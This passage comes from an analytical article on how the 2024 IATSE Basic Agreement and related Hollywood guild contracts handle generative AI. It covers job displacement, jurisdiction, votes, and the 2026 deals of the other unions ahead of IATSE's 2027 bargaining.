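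The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for trustworthy AI, has been the union's partner since December 4. Their joint research will cover crews' jobs, working conditions, privacy and creative work, and they also plan to develop practical responses. IATSE quoted Arnold on the need to "hold technology companies accountable", and Mozilla's Ziyaad Bhorat warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies control "both our imagination and our labor". Loeb has usually directed his own demands at the studios.

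The announcement gives no budget or schedule for the research. Notice to reopen the Hollywood contract is due by May 1, 2027, so the partners have about five months to produce anything that could inform the union's opening proposals.

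## What the 2024 contract delivered and what critics dispute

The 2024 Basic Agreement lets studios require crews to use AI, and crew members who do so remain covered by the contract. It sets no general minimum crew size and gives workers no share of the savings from AI. Loeb signed the agreement, so its terms are good evidence of how much of his argument the studios were willing to accept.

### The AI terms

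The text IATSE published begins with the producers' rights. A producer may use new technologies, including for creative work, and may require employees to use any AI system or its output. An employee can ask to discuss that decision, but only if the production schedule allows time. The producer can also refuse to let an employee use AI.

The main protection against job loss concerns prompts, the instructions a user gives an AI system. A producer may not require an employee to supply prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". The Motion Picture Editors Guild (IATSE Local 700) interprets this in its member guidance, *Emerging Technologies*, to mean that an employer cannot use an AI tool to give members another classification's work. On that reading, a studio couldn't make an assistant editor use AI to generate the temporary music that a music editor would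 normally supply.

But the clause applies only to prompts that a producer requires from an employee. It does not clearly cover software that runs without an employee's prompts. It also does not clearly cover a production that hires a smaller crew from the start, because nobody there has lost a job they already held.

If a studio breaks the AI terms, IATSE can go to arbitration and win money. But the arbitrator cannot prohibit or restrict the AI system, so the studio could pay and keep using it.

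Both sides call training the "preferred method" of dealing with the effects of new technology. A joint committee, due to meet within 90 days of ratification, is supposed to develop courses in AI tools and in skills for moving to other jobs. In place of funding terms, the contract article has only a bracketed note about discussing a funding mechanism. Loeb dated his signature November 3, 2025, more than 15 months after members ratified the deal. The two sides may have arranged the money elsewhere, but the article does not guarantee any.

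Loeb also signed a separate letter on AI, in which the studios acknowledge that they must negotiate over AI's impact on employees if the union asks, "as required by law". That wording suggests that the promise adds little to their existing duty. The letter is more useful in extending "technological change" clauses, which many West Coast locals already had, to the locals without them.

Law Insider's *Common use of Retraining Clause in Contracts* reproduces this kind of clause. If new technology permanently displaces a worker, the producer must "endeavor", at its own expense, to retrain them for an available job. To be eligible, the worker needs at least one "qualified year" with that producer, as defined in the severance terms. Under the 2024 deal, a qualified year takes 170 days of work, down from 200, according to the summary IATSE (2024) gave members before the vote. An editor who works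 60 days for each of three studios has no qualified year with any of them, despite working 180 days in total.

The letter also allows a producer to test an AI system on a real production "on a temporary basis" without triggering these clauses, and does not limit how long a test can last.

The contract also requires a producer to get a crew member's written consent before scanning their face or voice for a film, and the producer may not make consent a condition of employment. If someone sues over an employee's use of AI at work, the producer must generally pay for the defense if the employee followed the studio's rules. At the union's request, each producer must meet with it quarterly and identify significant AI technologies that the producer uses or plans to use. Up to eight union representatives can attend, but they must sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent them from warning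 the people a tool affects.

| Term | Protects jobs? | Protects jurisdiction? | Passes on AI's gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on required prompts | In some cases | Yes, on the Editors Guild's reading | No |
| Coverage for employees assigned to use AI | No | Partly | No |
| Training and retraining | Partly | No | No |
| Advance notice of subcontracting | No | Partly, by giving the union a warning | No |
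| Meetings and talks on AI's impact | Only if the talks produce something | Only if the talks produce something | Only if the talks produce something |
| Consent to scanning | No | No | No |
| Payment for using an employee's own AI system | No | No | No, it reimburses a cost |

IATSE's summary describes broader jurisdiction over AI work than the contract provides. The union told members that when an employer assigns AI to an employee, "that work is covered by the Agreement". The contract provides only that the *employee* stays covered while doing the work, and adds that the article does not alter the scope of existing agreements. If the work itself were covered, a producer would have to give it to the crew. Under the actual wording, if a producer's assistant generates a backdrop, the scenic artists' best argument for claiming that work is probably their own local's older list of duties. IATSE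 did warn members in the summary that the contract language was what counted.

Loeb got the streaming residuals he had asked for. They help fund the health plan "independent of the volume of work", and the pension plan also gets a bonus payment if a show reaches a certain number of views. The amounts do not depend on how much money AI saves.

### The vote and Loeb's claim for the deal

Members approved the Basic Agreement with 85.9 percent of the vote and the companion agreement for other parts of the country with 87.2 percent. Every local voted in favor. In Local 44, which represents property craftspeople, turnout was 71.2 percent and 89.2 percent voted yes, according to a notice that included IATSE's announcement.

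In that announcement, Loeb praised "critical protections preventing misuse of artificial intelligence from displacing IATSE members". The Directors Guild of America (2024) had also congratulated him on "critical job protections". Both descriptions are too strong. The limit on prompts prevents one kind of misuse, but a studio can follow every AI rule in the contract and still hire fewer people.

Members voted on the whole package, so the vote is not good evidence that they liked the AI terms. The contract raised minimum wages by 7, 4 and 3.5 percent over three years, or about 15 percent compounded, and put more money into the benefit plans. A New York Times report reprinted by Artdaily found that even members who worried about AI had little desire to strike while the industry was struggling.

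### Could crews have refused AI?

Cathy Repola, then executive director of the Editors Guild, told members at a town hall on the contract, "We cannot defy [AI] or attempt to prohibit its use." If everyone in the bargaining unit refused to use AI, she said, "the productions wouldn't be made here in this country". She added that crews did not have the writers' leverage. She and other leaders also argued that sweeping bans are less practical in a contract that covers dozens of crafts.

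Many members wanted limits on AI rather than a refusal, like the limits the writers won in their five-month strike in 2023, when studios agreed not to require writers to use AI for scripts or outlines. The writers also won rules on minimum staffing and the length of jobs. The production designer Christopher Glass objected to IATSE's language requiring crews to use AI if a studio asks. "I don't think it's necessary to say that," he said. "The writers don't have that provision."

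Repola's argument is strong against a complete ban but much weaker against the limits members actually asked for. Shows were already sending picture and sound editing abroad, and a ban would have given studios another reason to do it. A minimum crew size would also raise costs, but a studio might accept a small increase rather than move a production overseas.

Written By, the writers' magazine, reported that their guild had seen no evidence of the studios using AI to generate written material. It is unclear whether the limits prevented this or the studios had not yet wanted to do it.

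The World Socialist Web Site (2024), which is hostile to the union's leadership, complained that IATSE "did not even bother to organize a strike authorization vote" before settling, and concluded that the two sides had choreographed the talks to protect company profits. Loeb had said he would seek a vote only if there was no deal in time, so the lack of one does not prove that the talks were choreographed. But without a vote, he never found out what a formal strike threat could win on AI. Some labor experts told the Times that the union's terms may have been the best available in a downturn.

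The Writers Guild of America East won a stronger promise from ABC News in a contract that bars layoffs of current employees because of generative AI, Columbia Journalism Review reported. That would do little for most film crews, whose jobs end when the production does. A studio that needs fewer editors can hire fewer for the next show without laying anyone off. A comparable protection for crews would have to guarantee a minimum number of people or weeks of work on each production.

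### Does claiming the work save jobs?

At a town hall on the contract, Loeb answered that members should embrace any AI job that comes near their craft and "make ourselves the experts". He said this was how they would keep their jurisdiction and "keep people gainfully employed", according to a recording that a member gave the Times.

Thomas R. Moore, a veteran television editor, feared that members would keep jurisdiction over the work but lose much of the employment. A television editor spends about a week and a half on the first cut of an episode, then two to three weeks on revisions. He estimated that AI could remove a third of editors' workdays if it produced a credible first cut.

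Three editors usually share a season on his shows. With a third less work, two could do it. One editor would then lose their job, even though Local 700 members would still do all the remaining work and the union would have kept its full jurisdiction. If all three stayed but worked a third fewer paid days, an editor earning $150,000 a year would lose about $50,000.

Expertise also helps less as the tools get easier to use. An unnamed sound editor told the Times that software introduced about 15 years ago let editors remove unwanted noise from dialogue without splicing in another take, though it still took a trained ear to decide how much to remove. With newer generative tools, the editor said, someone with almost no training could get much the same result by pressing a few buttons. Loeb's advice works well for the older software. With the newer tools, a studio may still have to use a union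 member, but only because the contract requires it.

The Editors Guild's Emerging Technology Committee assessed guild members' jobs in its 2023 report, *Exposure to Emerging Technology by Occupation*. CineMontage called the prognosis "dire" in some cases and pointed to loggers and transcribers, whose duties AI could replicate, though imperfectly. The committee rated dialogue editors' workflows as high risk. It saw more security in jobs that depend on dealing with directors and executives, and its co-chair Harry Miller said a computer would not know which performances a director likes.

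Software that changes an actor's lip movements to match new dialogue could also create a new role, the "vubbing" editor, which the guild might add to sound editors' existing duties. The committee also sponsored a comparison between AI programs and human story analysts, who assess scripts for studios. The programs recommended making every script. That was a serious failure, but it applies only to the programs tested, and models have improved quickly since.

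The guild now asks members to report each AI tool the first time they use it on a project, partly to prepare for the next contract talks. Members can report anonymously, which removes some of the risk for freelancers who follow Loeb's later advice to report AI use. The guild also uses the form to ask about "scope creep", where someone has to do work that another department would normally do. The answers could show whether claiming AI work creates jobs for a craft or mostly takes them from a neighboring one.

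### The Animation Guild's separate contract

The Animation Guild began its own talks in August 2024, after the main contract had set a precedent. Nora Meek, a storyboard artist on its bargaining committee, said of the parent union's AI terms, "They're really hard to look at, honestly." Committee members hoped to improve on those terms, but some guild members worried that studios would treat them as the pattern to follow.

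The guild improved on them a little. Cartoon Brew reported that its members get written notice about generative AI and can suggest alternatives when they consult the production. A related contract for Disney's animation workers, published by The Animation Guild (2026), requires the producer to give advance notice to anyone it might ask to use generative AI. But *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*, citing Variety, noted that animators could not opt out of using it or stop their work from being used to train it.

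Three members of the negotiating committee opposed the deal. Michael Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, said the AI and outsourcing protections were too weak and could lead to many lost jobs. He wanted staffing minimums to protect crew sizes. The guild won minimums for its writers, so studios were willing to accept them for at least one small group.

Matt Braly, the creator of *Amphibia*, objected more specifically that a studio could give a storyboard artist an AI-generated script and expect the artist to fix it while drawing, for no extra pay. This would be the opposite of sharing in AI's gains, because the studio would save money on the script while the artist did some of the writer's work.

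Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, who served on the guild's AI committee, argued that an overwhelming "no" vote could give the guild leverage to get more. She acknowledged that members might lose other gains by rejecting the deal and left that choice to them.

The guild's board replied that the opponents were "a small minority" and that 90 percent of the negotiating team supported the agreement. It said the contract "balances progress with leverage", in a statement published by Animation Magazine (2024). The board also admitted that union contracts alone could not solve the AI problem and called for regulation, organizing and public support for human-made work.

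Members ratified the deal in December 2024 with 76.1 percent in favor and, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*, a historic turnout. The share voting no was still well above the roughly 14 percent who had opposed the Basic Agreement. Steve Kaplan, the guild's business representative, acknowledged that members wanted more done about generative AI. He promised to lobby for new laws, seek tax incentives for human-made work and file grievances over abuses.

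### AI or production moving abroad?

The Animation Guild's January 2024 study also contains the best-known forecast of job losses in this dispute, an estimate that AI could eliminate 62,000 entertainment jobs within three years (Los Angeles Times, *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns*, 2024). The guild was the only IATSE local among the study's four sponsors, alongside the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. The study is probably part of the research that the union's delegates relied on in Resolution 44.

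The forecast's three years are nearly over, and job losses have been heavy. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University, and production jobs had fallen even more steeply by early 2026. But these figures do not confirm the forecast, because they cover only one county, start more than a year before the study came out, and do not separate AI from other causes, such as the 2023 strikes.

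Union leaders have mostly blamed the slowdown on competition from abroad, as Loeb did at the 2025 convention. CineMontage (2026) reported that the Editors Guild's president and executive director led a delegation to Sacramento in April 2026 to lobby for a tax bill to support post-production. The guild's technology committee also cautioned that AI might not be entirely to blame for the slowdown and pointed to consolidation after the streaming boom.

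Workers who blame AI can cite a large drop in bookings for the mixers who record replacement dialogue, reported by Matt Klimek, a sound editor on the guild's board. The Times interviewed a dozen editors and other craftspeople in 2024, and most feared that AI had begun displacing them or soon would.

Production moving away and the end of the streaming boom explain the job losses up to early 2026 better than AI does. The decline began in 2022, before generative tools could do much film work, and affected crafts where AI can do very little. But this is weak evidence about the next few years. An editor could lose one show to another country and the next to software, and both losses would look the same in an employment total.

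The cause matters because the remedies differ. A tax credit can bring a production back to California, but it doesn't guarantee that the production will hire as many editors as before. Kaplan's idea of incentives for human-made work would address both problems if lawmakers could define "human-made" clearly enough to enforce the rule. Union leaders may also find it easier to campaign against foreign competition than for limits on AI, because studios also want tax incentives but would oppose the limits.

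### What the other unions won in 2026

The writers, actors and directors all settled before IATSE's turn to bargain in 2027, so their contracts are its obvious starting point. The writers' new deal gives them the right to meet each company twice a year about generative AI, according to *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions*, an April 2026 article from Loeb & Loeb, a law firm that shares Matthew Loeb's name by coincidence. The meetings can cover possible payment if a company uses writers' material to train AI systems sold to the public.

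IATSE already has more meetings than this, with quarterly company sessions and industry-wide ones twice a year. The discussion of training payments is new and useful to crews. Writers, like crew members, usually don't own the copyright in their work, but they still got training payments into their contract. As the law firm describes it, they seem to have won a right to discuss payment rather than a set rate.

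The actors' contract has new provisions on synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without a real actor. Crews have a direct interest in these provisions because synthetic performers, like scanned extras, need no costumer or makeup artist. Studios also agreed to contribute an extra 1 percent to the actors' pension plans, which are due to merge. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, but turnout was only 19.3 percent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

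The directors settled last. In 2023 they had relied on their existing creative rights to protect them from AI, but before the 2026 deal the law firm expected them to seek more specific limits, including on AI that creates material without the director's involvement. IATSE could seek a similar rule for its department heads, such as a ban on using AI to generate set designs without the production designer. That would protect department heads' control over the work, but not necessarily the number of people in the art department.

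In *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site called the three deals a surrender. It was responding to a Hollywood Reporter article that attributed the quiet talks to shrinking employment, the need for health plan money and the risk of another strike. The site argued that bad conditions were a reason to fight harder. IATSE will face similar conditions in 2027, but it has more to gain from a fight over AI because its members do much of the work that AI tools could shorten.

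Copying the other unions' terms would not meet Loeb's 2024 demand for a share of the labor savings from AI. Neither the training payments that writers can now discuss nor the actors' extra pension money is tied to those savings. If IATSE wants a share, it will have to propose its own way to measure the savings.
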